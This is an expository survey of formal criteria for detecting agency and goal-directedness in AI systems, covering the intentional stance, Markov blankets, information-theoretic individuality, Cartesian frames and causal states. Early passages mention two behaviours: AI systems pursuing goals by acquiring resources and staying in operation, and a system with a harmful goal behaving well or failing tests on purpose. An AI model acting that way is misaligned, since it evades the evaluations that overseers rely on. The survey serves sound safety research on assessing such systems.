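# Observer-independent criteria for detecting agency and goal-directedness in AI systems

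## The question and the cases used to test the answers

Agency is a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. Biologists look for it in bacteria that swim towards food, philosophers in people who act for reasons, and engineers in programs that choose moves in a game. Goal-directedness, the narrower property central to agency, means that a system behaves as it does because of where the behaviour leads. Both properties are hard to test for because an observer can describe almost any object as if it pursued a goal. A criterion is observer-independent if it gives the same result under every admissible description of the system, or if it includes a stated rule that determines the description. Researchers have proposed such criteria in terms of information theory, dynamical systems and causal models.

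Anyone assessing an AI system has practical reasons to want an observer-independent criterion for agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a safety reason. A system that competently pursues a goal may go on pursuing it in conditions its designers never anticipated, and very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation. An assessor who knows the goal can infer something about how the system will behave in untested situations. The question also applies to existing systems. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that reinforcement learning systems, which adjust their behaviour to earn a numerical reward, meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search ahead through a model of their environment may reasonably count as acting for reasons.

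Behaviour alone is weak evidence of agency or goal-directedness. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that a system which keeps failing at a task may lack the ability rather than the goal, and that a system with a harmful goal may behave well, or fail a test on purpose, when doing so serves the goal. In their own experiment, a language model steered a figure across a small grid to a target square, and one version included a key that opened nothing. The model collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. These figures are equally consistent with a weak desire for keys and with a habit carried over from games in which keys matter. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) describes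 using outward behaviour as the only evidence for agency as circular, because behaviour then becomes the criterion for agency and a system that merely imitates an agent meets it.

### Why a goal-based description settles nothing

A rock that rolls downhill can be described as having the goal of reaching the bottom. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, add that the same rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock, and that a broken thermostat, stuck on one output, could have the goal of producing that output. The same problem arises mathematically in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. If a reward function gives zero to every outcome, all actions are equally good, so every policy is optimal and the function fits any behaviour. A policy here is a rule, possibly random and possibly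 with memory, that maps what a system observes to what it does.

Cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in animals and machines, ran into the same difficulty at the start. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour "purposeful" if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. They conceded that the phrase was vague and used examples to clarify it. A clock, though designed for a purpose, did not qualify because its movement tends to no final condition, nor did a gun, because it can be fired at random. They thought a target-seeking torpedo did qualify because signals from the target correct its course, which engineers call negative feedback. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noticed that they defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, which includes a static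 object as long as other objects move around it. The negative-feedback criterion withstands this objection better than the definition does, because anyone can inspect the torpedo's wiring, but someone still has to say which quantity counts as the error.

### The intentional stance

The most influential response is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance starts from its composition and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it works as designed, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. People using it work out which beliefs the thing ought to have given its place in the world, and which desires it ought to have, then predict that it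 will act on those beliefs to further those desires. On Dennett's view, to have beliefs and desires is simply to be a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity.

Dennett saw that the definition might apply to everything. Someone could attribute to a lectern the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to remain there above all else, and correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett excludes the lectern because these attributions add no predictive power. People already knew what it would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

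On that answer, whether a system has goals may seem to depend on who is predicting it. An engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning desires, and a clever enough physicist could perhaps do the same for a person. Dennett imagines Martians who predict events on Wall Street by computing the motion of every particle. They foresee the exact finger movements of a broker who orders 500 shares, but they miss that countless other movements of finger or voice would have had the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not the Martians notice it. Dennett concludes that adopting the intentional stance is a free decision, but the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly objective".

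Dennett's argument makes it a matter of fact whether a given interpretation succeeds, but he accepts that two rival interpretations may predict about equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. He expects such ties to matter little for people, because richer senses and a wider range of actions rule out more interpretations. The internal states of a simple thermostat could serve just as well to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, but a device that also recognises shivering occupants, buys its own fuel and checks the weather stripping would work in hardly any other setting. How tightly the interpretation of a trained neural network is constrained in this way is an empirical question, and Dennett's argument gives no measure of it. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds a stricter demand, the "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways, in response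 to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases, so describing them by their shared goal unifies them in a way that a description of mechanisms does not. An ordinary thermostat fails the condition, since one mechanism accounts for every closing of its switch. Formal measures based on the intentional stance quantify predictive success.

### Four conditions for agency

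Another tradition starts from organisms. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) proposes three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for agency. The system must define its own individuality, be an active source of what passes between it and its environment, and regulate that activity by its own norms. The paper's examples show that a system can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A gas in a container meets none of them, since the container sets its limits. A person with a Parkinsonian tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but does not regulate it by any norm. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warmth meets its needs, but the mother is the active source. A bacterium that burns its own fuel to swim towards food meets all three conditions.

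Abel and colleagues split the condition on norms in two, which gives the four conditions used here: individuality, source of action, goals or norms, and adaptivity. Adaptivity means that the system selects its outputs in response to its inputs to further the goal.

The two groups draw opposite conclusions from nearly the same list of conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a system must define its own boundary. If an observer defined it, that observer, also an individual, would need another observer to define its boundary, and so on without end. They argue that the system must also supply its own norms, because a designer's judgement that a robot performs well is the designer's norm. Abel and colleagues hold that applying each condition requires a prior commitment, and conclude that agency is always relative to a set of these commitments, which they call a reference frame. For example,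 a working thermostat changes its output whenever the room crosses the set temperature, but the rule linking temperature to output never changes, so whether the thermostat adapts depends on which kind of change counts.

### Entropy, mutual information, Markov processes and intervention

Most proposed criteria use the same few mathematical tools, and one example is enough to introduce nearly all of them. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid. It sees cheese on the left or on the right, each with probability 1/2, and moves towards it with probability 0.8.

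Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), the entropy in bits is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). The position of the cheese has entropy −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit. For an observer who knows where the cheese is, the mouse's move still has entropy −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits.

Mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). The mouse goes left half the time, so its move has 1 bit of uncertainty, which falls to 0.722 bits once we know where the cheese is. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. It would be 1 bit for a mouse that always found the cheese and 0 for one that ignored it.

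Both quantities depend on which variables the description includes, and this matters when entropy is used to test for goals. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, equates pursuit of a goal with a fall in entropy, because many starting states end in a few final ones. One example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper who lets gas molecules pass from the right chamber of a box to the left but not back. If there are ten molecules, each equally likely to start in either chamber, the entropy of their positions falls from 10 bits to 0, and the gas appears to have the goal of gathering on the left. If the description also includes the demon's memory, which records where each molecule began, the total entropy stays at 10 bits and the apparent goal disappears.

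In a Markov process, the next state depends on the past only through the present state. Suppose a counter repeats the outputs left, left, right. If the state is only the latest output, the process is not Markov. A left is followed by another left half the time and by a right half the time, so the average uncertainty about the next output is ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 = 0.667 bits. Using the last two outputs as the state reduces that uncertainty to 0 and makes the process Markov.

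An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer affect it, while the rest of the system follows the same rules as before. Seeing the mouse go left raises the probability that the cheese is on the left from 0.5 to P(cheese left | move left) = (0.5 × 0.8)/0.5 = 0.8. If an experimenter pushes the mouse left, the probability doesn't change, so P(cheese left | do(move left)) = 0.5. A soft intervention changes how a variable responds to its causes instead of fixing its value. For example, an experimenter could rearrange the grid so that a step to the left carries the mouse to the right.

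### Seven test cases

The mouse and the counter are two of seven systems chosen so that a criterion that handles one easily is likely to have trouble with another.

| Case | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Sight of cheese, left or right with probability 1/2 each | Moves to the side of the cheese with probability 0.8, to the other side with probability 0.2 |
| Noisy wire | A signal, left or right with probability 1/2 each | Passes the signal on unchanged with probability 0.8, reversed with probability 0.2 |
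| Counter | None | Left, left, right, repeated for ever |
| Thermostat | Room temperature | Boiler on below 20 °C, off otherwise |
| Rock | None | Stays in a pipe that it happens to fit, and so blocks the water |
| Frozen network | The observations so far | An action, chosen by a neural network whose weights no longer change after training |
| Look-up table | The observations so far | An action, drawn from a stored copy of the network's probabilities for that history |

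The mouse and the wire share every input-output probability, so both score 0.278 bits, and a criterion that uses only those probabilities cannot distinguish them. One could accept that the wire, connected to the right apparatus, is as much of an agent as this mouse. Those who find that absurd need another kind of evidence, most obviously from soft intervention. If steps to the left began to carry the mouse to the right, a real mouse would probably learn to step the other way, whereas the wire would go on as before.

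The counter needs more memory than the wire and uses no input. It rules out criteria that internal complexity alone would satisfy. The rock, from Kenton and colleagues, rules out criteria that need only a good result, whether or not it was pursued. It is a perfect size for stopping the water, but it would not adjust if the pipe were wider. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a similar case in which a cheese-craving stone replaces the mouse. Because the stone cannot move, it has only one behaviour available, so random and optimal conduct are the same and observation cannot distinguish them.

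Sources disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. Dennett treats it as a degenerate believer, at the bottom of a scale with people at the top, and it fits the 1943 account of purpose as negative feedback. Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if the heater began to cool the room. The thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so by their criterion it is not an agent. Designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They reason the same way about the frozen network: the learned policy is in general not an agent, but the training process is. This is awkward for an assessor because the policy is what gets deployed. The verdict may not apply to every frozen network, however, because one that takes its earlier observations as input can respond within a single task to signs that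 its actions have new effects, even though its weights are fixed.

The look-up table has the same policy as the network, including what it would do on inputs that never arrive. It is also enormous, needing 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows for histories of just 20 binary observations. The case descends from Block's argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could match in all their actual and potential behaviour yet process information differently, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on that processing. A criterion can separate the table from the network only if it depends on the system's internals; otherwise, stored answers must count as much as computed ones. Defenders of the table can point out that its entries come from the network, so whatever shaped the network's behaviour also shaped the table's.

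### Three grades of independence

"Observer-independent" has stronger and weaker senses, depending on how much the assessor has to supply before the test gives an answer. In the strictest sense, the assessor chooses no boundary, variables or hypothesis, and the test identifies the agents and their goals from a complete record or model of what happens. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) worked towards this with toy universes, which are Markov processes of many variables in which essentially the same laws hold everywhere. Biehl looked for patterns across space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable, proposed these as the entities that might be agents, and defined action and perception for them, but did not define goal pursuit. The variables are also given in a toy universe, whereas someone studying a real machine has to choose them.

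In a weaker sense, a criterion is observer-independent if it gives a unique answer once the assessor has chosen the interface, the sets of observations and actions through which a system and its environment affect each other. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example. It describes systems as channels, which are the probabilities of outputs given inputs, and makes no claim about what lies inside. For a given interface, it distinguishes the agent's channel (actions given observations), the environment's channel (observations given actions) and the joint stream of both, which has no input. Each has exactly one minimal model that predicts as well as the whole history does, so two assessors who agree on the interface and the channel must arrive at the same model. That model is the same for the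 mouse as for the wire, and for the network as for the table, and it does not specify a goal.

The weakest sense of "observer-independent" covers a score relative to a stated hypothesis. MacDermott and colleagues suppose that the mouse values cheese at +1 and its absence at −1, and measure how much better than random guessing this hypothesis predicts the mouse's moves. The average log-probability is −0.50 under the hypothesis and −0.69 under random guessing, so the score is 0.19 nats (natural-log units), or 0.278 bits. This equals the mutual information because, in this symmetrical case, the two sides are equally likely by chance. For a hypothesis about something the mouse cannot affect, the score is 0. Anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same numbers, but they depend on the hypothesis as well as the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the hypothesis can ever be precise enough.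 For example, winning a tennis match and winning it in under a certain number of minutes are different goals, but a player's behavior may fit both.

Every criterion below has a place on this scale, and replacing an assessor's choice with a stated rule can sometimes move a criterion up it. For example, instead of naming a goal, an assessor might take whichever hypothesis about the goal scores highest. The result then depends on that rule, which fails if the hypotheses may concern the system's own outputs. As MacDermott and colleagues note, any deterministic policy is then maximally goal-directed, and the counter gets the top score for the goal of outputting left, left, right.

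## Where the system ends and its environment begins

A test that starts from a chosen interface already fixes which things belong to the system. A strictly observer-independent test has to derive the boundary from the dynamics, meaning the rules or records of how the variables change over time. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that n variables allow 2ⁿ − 2 possible boundaries if neither the system nor the environment can be empty. That is 14 boundaries for four variables and 1,048,574 for twenty.

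### Markov blankets and the free energy principle

A Markov blanket is a set of variables b that, once known, makes the internal state x statistically independent of the external state y: p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) p(y | b).

Suppose the mouse's eyes report the side of the cheese correctly with probability 0.9, and its brain state copies the report correctly with probability 0.9. Brain and cheese then agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so each carries information about the other. Now suppose we know that the eyes report "left". The cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, the brain state is "left" with probability 0.9, and both are true with probability 0.81, the product of the two. Given the eyes' report, the brain state adds no information about the cheese, so the eyes are a blanket.

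The idea of a Markov blanket comes from Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) defines a variable's blanket as its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Since every variable in such a network has a blanket, having one is weak evidence that something is an individual, and even weaker evidence that it is an agent.

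The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, asks more of the blanket. It divides the blanket into sensory states and active states, and assumes that internal and external states influence each other only through these. According to the principle, any system with such a blanket that settles into a steady state can be interpreted as performing Bayesian inference about its surroundings. The central quantity is the variational free energy:

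F = −log p(b) + D(q(y) ‖ p(y | b))

The first term is the surprise, which is large when the blanket is in an improbable state. The second term, which is never negative, measures how far a belief q about the outside is from the correct probabilities given the blanket's state. Changing q to lower F therefore brings the belief closer to the correct one. If the principle held for every blanket, finding a blanket would be enough to identify both a boundary and something like beliefs, without relying on an interpreter.

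### The technical dispute

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) points out that the literature used two definitions of a blanket. The first requires that internal and external variables do not directly influence each other. The second requires that the system's long-run distribution satisfy the statistical condition above. The paper uses small numerical examples to show that neither definition implies the other.

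The first example has one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable. Each drifts back towards zero at rate 1 under random noise, and every influence between variables that the first definition permits has strength −2/3. The external and internal variables do not influence each other directly. In a system of this kind, the statistical condition holds only if the entry for these two variables in the inverse of the covariance matrix is zero. Here the entry is −12/85, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15 between inside and outside even when the sensory and active values are known. This correlation remains because inside and outside have affected each other through the blanket's past values, which cannot be recovered from its present values.

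In the second example, by contrast, the inside and the outside influence each other directly, but the statistical blanket is still perfect because these influences, of about −0.08, exactly cancel the leftover correlation.

Biehl and colleagues also showed that the original theorem linking blankets to inference fails even for systems that satisfy both definitions. The belief that the theorem requires may not exist, and where it does, it can be arbitrarily far from the correct probabilities.

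Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that some of the observations "are correct and none confound the FEP". The critique mainly addressed the 2013 formulation, while the reply relies on a newer one, in which the belief depends on the most likely internal state given the blanket instead of the actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues agree that their disproof does not apply to this proposal, but they object that the most likely internal state is a function of the sensory and active states alone, so it cannot contain more information about the outside than those states do. It is then unclear why anyone should attribute the belief to the inside rather than to the interface, which is a serious problem for someone looking for an agent.

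Newer versions also add a condition to the step from sparse influence to statistical independence. A system's motion has one part that leads towards more probable states and another, the solenoidal flow, that circulates without making the state any more probable. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) derives the blanket by assuming that no solenoidal flow couples inside and outside. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) finds that the link to free energy, as usually presented, needs the much stronger assumption that no solenoidal flow couples any two of the four groups of variables. Biehl and colleagues had shown that when a similar restriction is combined with the first definition of a blanket, the sensory states can no longer influence the internal states directly, which makes it doubtful that the sensory states are sensory in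 any useful sense.

Aguilera and colleagues found that, in the simplest suitable systems, which are linear, noisy and weakly coupled, the requirements hold only in a narrow range of parameters. In that range, perception and action mirror each other in a way that would be highly unusual in a living thing. They also objected to treating the average motion of many trajectories as the motion of the average state. Similarly, a population's behaviour may maximise fitness on average, but we could infer little from that about what one organism, with its own history, will do next. Friston and colleagues had already relaxed the claim, saying that the inference appears only on average. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that the critique found an ambiguity about the motion of the most likely state, but argue that Aguilera and colleagues misread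 surprise and free energy, especially where their minima lie.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) raises a more philosophical objection. In its original use, a Markov blanket is a feature of a scientist's model, and it can change when the scientist models different variables. Treating it as a physical boundary requires further premises that the mathematics does not supply. The paper calls the first notion a "Pearl blanket", after Judea Pearl, who introduced the term "Markov blanket", and the second a "Friston blanket". A Markov blanket can be an objective fact about a given set of variables, but someone has to choose the variables, so this objection would stand even if all the technical problems were fixed.

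### Individuality as information carried forward

Another approach looks for a part of the world that predicts its own future. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, wanted a procedure that visitors to another planet could use to find living individuals without knowing what they looked like. Let S be the present state of a candidate system, E the state of its environment and S′ the system's next state. The chain rule for mutual information splits what S and E jointly reveal about S′ in two ways:

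I(S,E; S′) = I(S; S′) + I(E; S′ | S)

I(S,E; S′) = I(E; S′) + I(S; S′ | E)

The first line attributes to the system everything that its own state could have predicted, and the rest to the environment. The second line counts the environment's contribution first, which leaves the system only what the environment could not have predicted. The two lines give two measures of how far the system determines its own future: A* = I(S; S′) and A = I(S; S′ | E). The remaining term in the first line, I(E; S′ | S), measures how much the environment adds. When this term is zero, the system is "informationally closed", although the environment may still act on it in ways that the system's own state already predicts.

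Four rules for a one-bit system show how these measures behave. In every case S is a fair coin. E is an independent fair coin except in the last row, where it always matches S.

| Rule for the next state | A* = I(S; S′) | A = I(S; S′ \| E) | I(E; S′ \| S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S′ = S | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| S′ = E | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| S′ = S XOR E | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| S′ = S, with E always equal to S | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

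XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. Knowing only S doesn't help predict S′, because the environment's coin is equally likely to preserve the bit or flip it. S′ has 1 bit of entropy whether or not S is known, so A* = 0. For someone who already knows E, learning S reduces the uncertainty about S′ from 1 bit to 0, so A = 1. The two measures give the lowest and highest possible values for the same system, and in the last row these values are reversed.

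Both values are exact, so better estimates or more data would not decide between them. A later version of the work, *The information theory of individuality*, treats them as measures of different things. It associates A* with organisms, which carry much of what they need to know about their surroundings, and A with colonies, which depend on continuing interaction with theirs. It also divides the total information into four parts: information unique to the system, unique to the environment, shared by both, and available only from the two together. In the XOR case, all the information is of the last kind. This explains why the two measures disagree but does not settle the disagreement, and researchers still dispute how to define the four parts.

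Krakauer and colleagues propose finding the boundary by starting with a small system and moving variables into it from the environment. If a new variable does not increase the system's autonomy, it was included needlessly. In the XOR case, the answer depends on how autonomy is measured. Suppose the environment's coin is tossed again at every step, and move the coin into the system. The enlarged system predicts one of its two next bits, so A* rises from 0 to 1 and the coin belongs inside by that measure. By A, the coin belongs outside, because A was already 1 and does not change.

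A more general difficulty, which the later version acknowledges, is that neither measure can fall as the system grows, so the whole universe scores at least as high as anything in it. A precise boundary requires a penalty for size, and someone has to set that penalty. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter rule, under which a group of species counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts do and any addition makes the prediction worse. Because additions cannot lower the raw measures, this rule must use a score that accounts for size in some way. The researchers also chose to simplify the environment to the total population of all species outside the group.

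The scores also depend on the number of time steps and the set of runs the assessor considers. In the XOR case, if the environment's coin keeps its value instead of being tossed again at each step, the original bit returns after two steps, so A* is 0 over one step and 1 bit over two. A rock that sits in the same place in every run scores 0 on every measure because its state has no entropy. If the assessor instead considers runs in which the same rock is equally likely to start in either of two places and stays where it starts, A* is 1 bit.

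### Individuals that move

Methods based on Markov blankets or predictive measures usually define the system as a fixed set of variables. This suits a machine in a laboratory but not an individual that moves through its medium. The standard example is the glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, and a live cell stays live if two or three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. Every cell follows the same rule, so no membrane separates the glider from the rest of the grid, and after a while the glider has none of its original cells.

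Biehl discusses the cognitive scientist Randall Beer's attempt to find the glider's boundary. Beer looked for organisational closure, in which the processes that make up a structure together produce the conditions they need to continue, and derived the boundary from that. The boundary includes dead cells as well as the five live ones, because a stray live cell next to those five can destroy the glider. Beer also described which disturbances a glider can survive, which amounts to a simple account of perception. But the criteria for closure remained informal, so when closure lapses briefly or one structure turns into another, someone has to decide whether the individual has survived.

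Biehl argues that many formal methods pick out structures at each moment but do not determine which earlier structure is identical with which later one. For example, when two gliders collide and one emerges, these methods do not determine whether it is either of the originals. Biehl includes the Markov blanket of Friston's 2013 paper in this criticism.

The alternative is to evaluate whole histories. A spatiotemporal pattern specifies the values of certain variables at certain times, and may involve different cells at different times. For any way of dividing the pattern into parts, Biehl compares its probability with the probability it would have if the parts were independent:

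integration = log₂ [ p(pattern) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …) ]

The pattern's score is the lowest value that any possible division gives, and the pattern counts as an entity if that score is positive.

One of Biehl's test universes contains two independent bits that never change. If each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the pattern "the first bit is 1 now and 1 at the next step" has probability 1/2. If its two parts were independent, that probability would be 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the pattern's integration is log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4) = 1 bit. The pattern "both bits are 1 now" has probability 1/4, which equals the product of its parts' probabilities, so its integration is 0 and the pair is not an entity, though the history of each bit is.

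This method needs no boundary, and it determines identity over time by construction. However, it requires a lot of computation. A pattern of only ten variables has 115,975 possible divisions, and Biehl considers the calculation infeasible for large systems without significant approximation. The criterion is also very broad. Biehl notes that soap bubbles meet it, and by the same reasoning, so would a rock whose position varies between runs.

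### Starting from choices

A Cartesian frame starts from a division between agent and environment and derives the interface from it. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* defines a frame as a set of ways the agent could be, a set of ways the environment could be, and a function that assigns a possible world to each combination. If an agent can carry an umbrella or not, and the weather can be rainy or sunny, there are four worlds. The agent controls a fact if one of its options guarantees the fact and another rules it out, whatever the environment does. In this example, the agent controls whether it has an umbrella.

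Observation is also defined in terms of choice. An agent can observe rain if, for any two of its options, it has a third that matches the first when it rains and the second when it doesn't. The simple umbrella-carrier has no such option, but adding "carry it only in rain" and "carry it only in sun" makes rain observable. These definitions do not require inputs and outputs to be specified in advance, and they imply that no agent with a real choice can both observe and control the same fact.

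The analyst has to specify the frame, because Cartesian frames make the consequences of a boundary precise but don't select one. The same worlds allow many frames, and swapping agent and environment in any of them produces another valid frame. If the agent is a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella and the environment is the weather, the swap makes the weather the agent and the person its environment.

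### Boundaries around a learned policy

The boundary of a trained neural network can plausibly be drawn in several places. Abel and colleagues mention one boundary that includes only the last few layers and another that includes every layer and the random number generator. A person deploying the network might also include the surrounding software, with its stored notes and tools. Markov blankets do little to narrow the choice. In a plain feed-forward network, each layer receives input only from the layer before it, so within a single pass every layer is a blanket between the earlier layers and the later ones.

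The choice of boundary affects quantities that reinforcement learning researchers often treat as facts about the problem. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) begins with a program that learns to play a video game from the screen image. The image is usually shrunk before it reaches the network. This step can count as the last part of the environment or the first part of the agent, and the program runs identically either way.

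Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. Only one action is available, and the program always predicts a reward of 0.5. If the two situations count as different observations, the correct predictions are 1 and 0, and the mean squared error is ½(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.25. If an earlier processing step outside the boundary merges them, the correct prediction is 0.5 and the error is 0. In this one-step problem, the error is the squared Bellman error, a standard measure of how far a value estimate is from the reward received plus the estimated value of what follows. A standard guarantee of the program's performance also changes, from −0.5 when the situations are separate to 0.5 when they are merged, although the program's actual average reward is 0.5 in both cases.

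Optimal policies also change with the boundary. In another of Jiang's examples, a task ends in a reward with probability p, and earlier moves can raise p. The final draw can be redescribed as a hidden state in which the right last move always wins. If the agent can observe that state, it can win every time whatever its earlier moves, so raising p brings no benefit. If the boundary hides the state, the agent can do better only by raising p. Early moves that do not raise p can therefore be optimal at one boundary and not at the other, which is a problem for any test that infers a goal by comparing behaviour with the optimum. The average return of a fixed policy from a given distribution of starting states does not change, because anyone can estimate it by running the system repeatedly, without deciding where the agent begins.

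Many networks output probabilities, from which a separate piece of code, the sampler, draws an action. This sampler, too, could belong to the system or to its environment. Suppose a network behaves like the mouse and moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. If the sampler is inside the boundary, observation and action share 0.278 bits of information. If the sampler's random number counts as a further observation, the cheese and the number together determine the action, and the shared information is 1 bit. Jiang calls the extreme version of this "boundary 0", where the environment's state includes all the random numbers and every transition is therefore deterministic.

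The XOR case arises again when software keeps a one-bit note that a memoryless network flips whenever its latest observation, a fair coin, is 1. The next note is then the current note XOR the observation. If the boundary includes the note and the note is treated as the system's state, A is 1 bit and A* is 0. If the boundary encloses only the network, the note is part of the environment, and A is 0 because the network's previous activity adds nothing to what the current note and observation already determine. Moving one bit of storage inside the boundary therefore raises A from its minimum to its maximum in this case, while the weights and the behaviour of the whole assembly stay the same. Tools are even harder to place. Abel and colleagues cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity.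 A procedure that keeps enlarging the system as long as A* does not fall would include the notes, the tools and eventually the user.

A misplaced boundary can make a system appear to have control that it lacks. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) tests for such errors in a toy world where an outside schedule drives events. If the modeller treats the schedule as the system's own action, the system seems to have 1 bit of control over its surroundings, although it has none under the correct model. The same error can occur when software wakes a network at fixed times, and recordings of the network's behaviour may not reveal it. An experimenter can check for it by changing the timer while leaving the network alone.

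Intervention also helps where one trained network runs as many copies. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) studies patterns in cellular automata such as the Game of Life. Two exact copies cannot be distinguished by their contents, since each can be reconstructed from the other with almost no extra information, so the paper measures separation by how information responds to interventions. Separation is then a matter of degree. Individuals appear, split and merge as a parameter varies, and the range over which a split persists indicates how distinct they are. The corresponding experiment for two copies of a network is to alter the notes of one and see whether the other behaves differently. If they share a memory, it probably will, and a boundary around either copy alone will leave out part of what determines its behaviour.

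## Causal states: the minimal predictive model of a policy

Two assessors who agree on a system's boundary may still describe its internals differently. One might count the lines of a program, while the other counts the neurons of a network that behaves identically. Computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes, avoids having to choose between such descriptions by deriving a system's states from the predictions that its past behaviour supports. These states form the smallest model that predicts the system's future behaviour as well as its whole history does.

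### Building an epsilon-machine

The simplest case is a system with outputs but no inputs, such as the counter that repeats left, left, right. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, treat two histories h and h′ as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

h ~ h′ if and only if P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

A causal state is a class of histories that all give the same prediction of the future. Every history of the counter ends in one of three ways. After a right, the next three outputs are left, left, right. After a right and one left, they are left, right, left. After two lefts, they are right, left, left. These futures differ, so the counter has three causal states. Other facts about its past, such as how long it has been running, don't affect its future outputs, so they aren't part of the causal state.

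A causal state and the next output together determine the next causal state. If every future has the same probability after either of two histories, this includes the futures that begin with a particular output, so the two histories remain in the same causal state after that output occurs. The epsilon-machine consists of the causal states, the probability of each output in each state, and the state that output leads to.

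The statistical complexity C of a process is the entropy of its causal states, which is the memory needed for optimal prediction. The counter spends a third of its time in each state, so C = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Earlier tosses of a coin don't help predict the next one, so the coin has one causal state and C = 0. Statistical complexity differs from randomness, since the perfectly predictable counter has a higher C than the coin.

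Causal states can also be more compact than any list of recent outputs. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2018) describes a process that emits 0s and 1s, in which 1s always come in blocks of even length. After an even number of 1s, the next output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After an odd number, it must be 1. Someone who remembers only the last ten outputs can't always tell which case applies, because all ten may be 1s. Two causal states, "even so far" and "odd so far", are enough. The process is in the even state two-thirds of the time, so C = 0.918 bits.

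Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" only in a weak sense that they trace to the philosopher David Hume, in which one kind of event causes another if the second regularly follows the first. Causal states can therefore be constructed from observed probabilities alone, without intervention.

### Why the model is optimal and unique

Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that no grouping of histories predicts better than causal states, that none with equal accuracy uses less memory, and that causal states are the only grouping that achieves both. The accuracy result follows from the definition, because all histories in a causal state give the same probabilities for the future. Knowing the state is therefore as useful for prediction as knowing the entire history.

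Causal states use the least memory of any set of states that predicts equally well, because such a set can split a causal state into smaller ones but can't mix histories from two of them. A state that mixed them would forecast the average of two different probability distributions, and averaging different distributions always adds uncertainty. In the process with even blocks, someone who loses track of whether the current run is even or odd expects a 1 with probability 2/3, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the next output. Someone who keeps track has 1 bit of uncertainty two-thirds of the time and none otherwise, an average of 0.667 bits.

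The rival's state R therefore determines the causal state S, so H(R) = H(S) + H(R|S). Because H(R|S) is never negative, the rival needs at least as much memory as the causal-state model. If they need the same amount, H(R|S) is zero, and each causal state corresponds to exactly one rival state. The two models then differ only in the names of their states and in how they treat histories that have probability zero.

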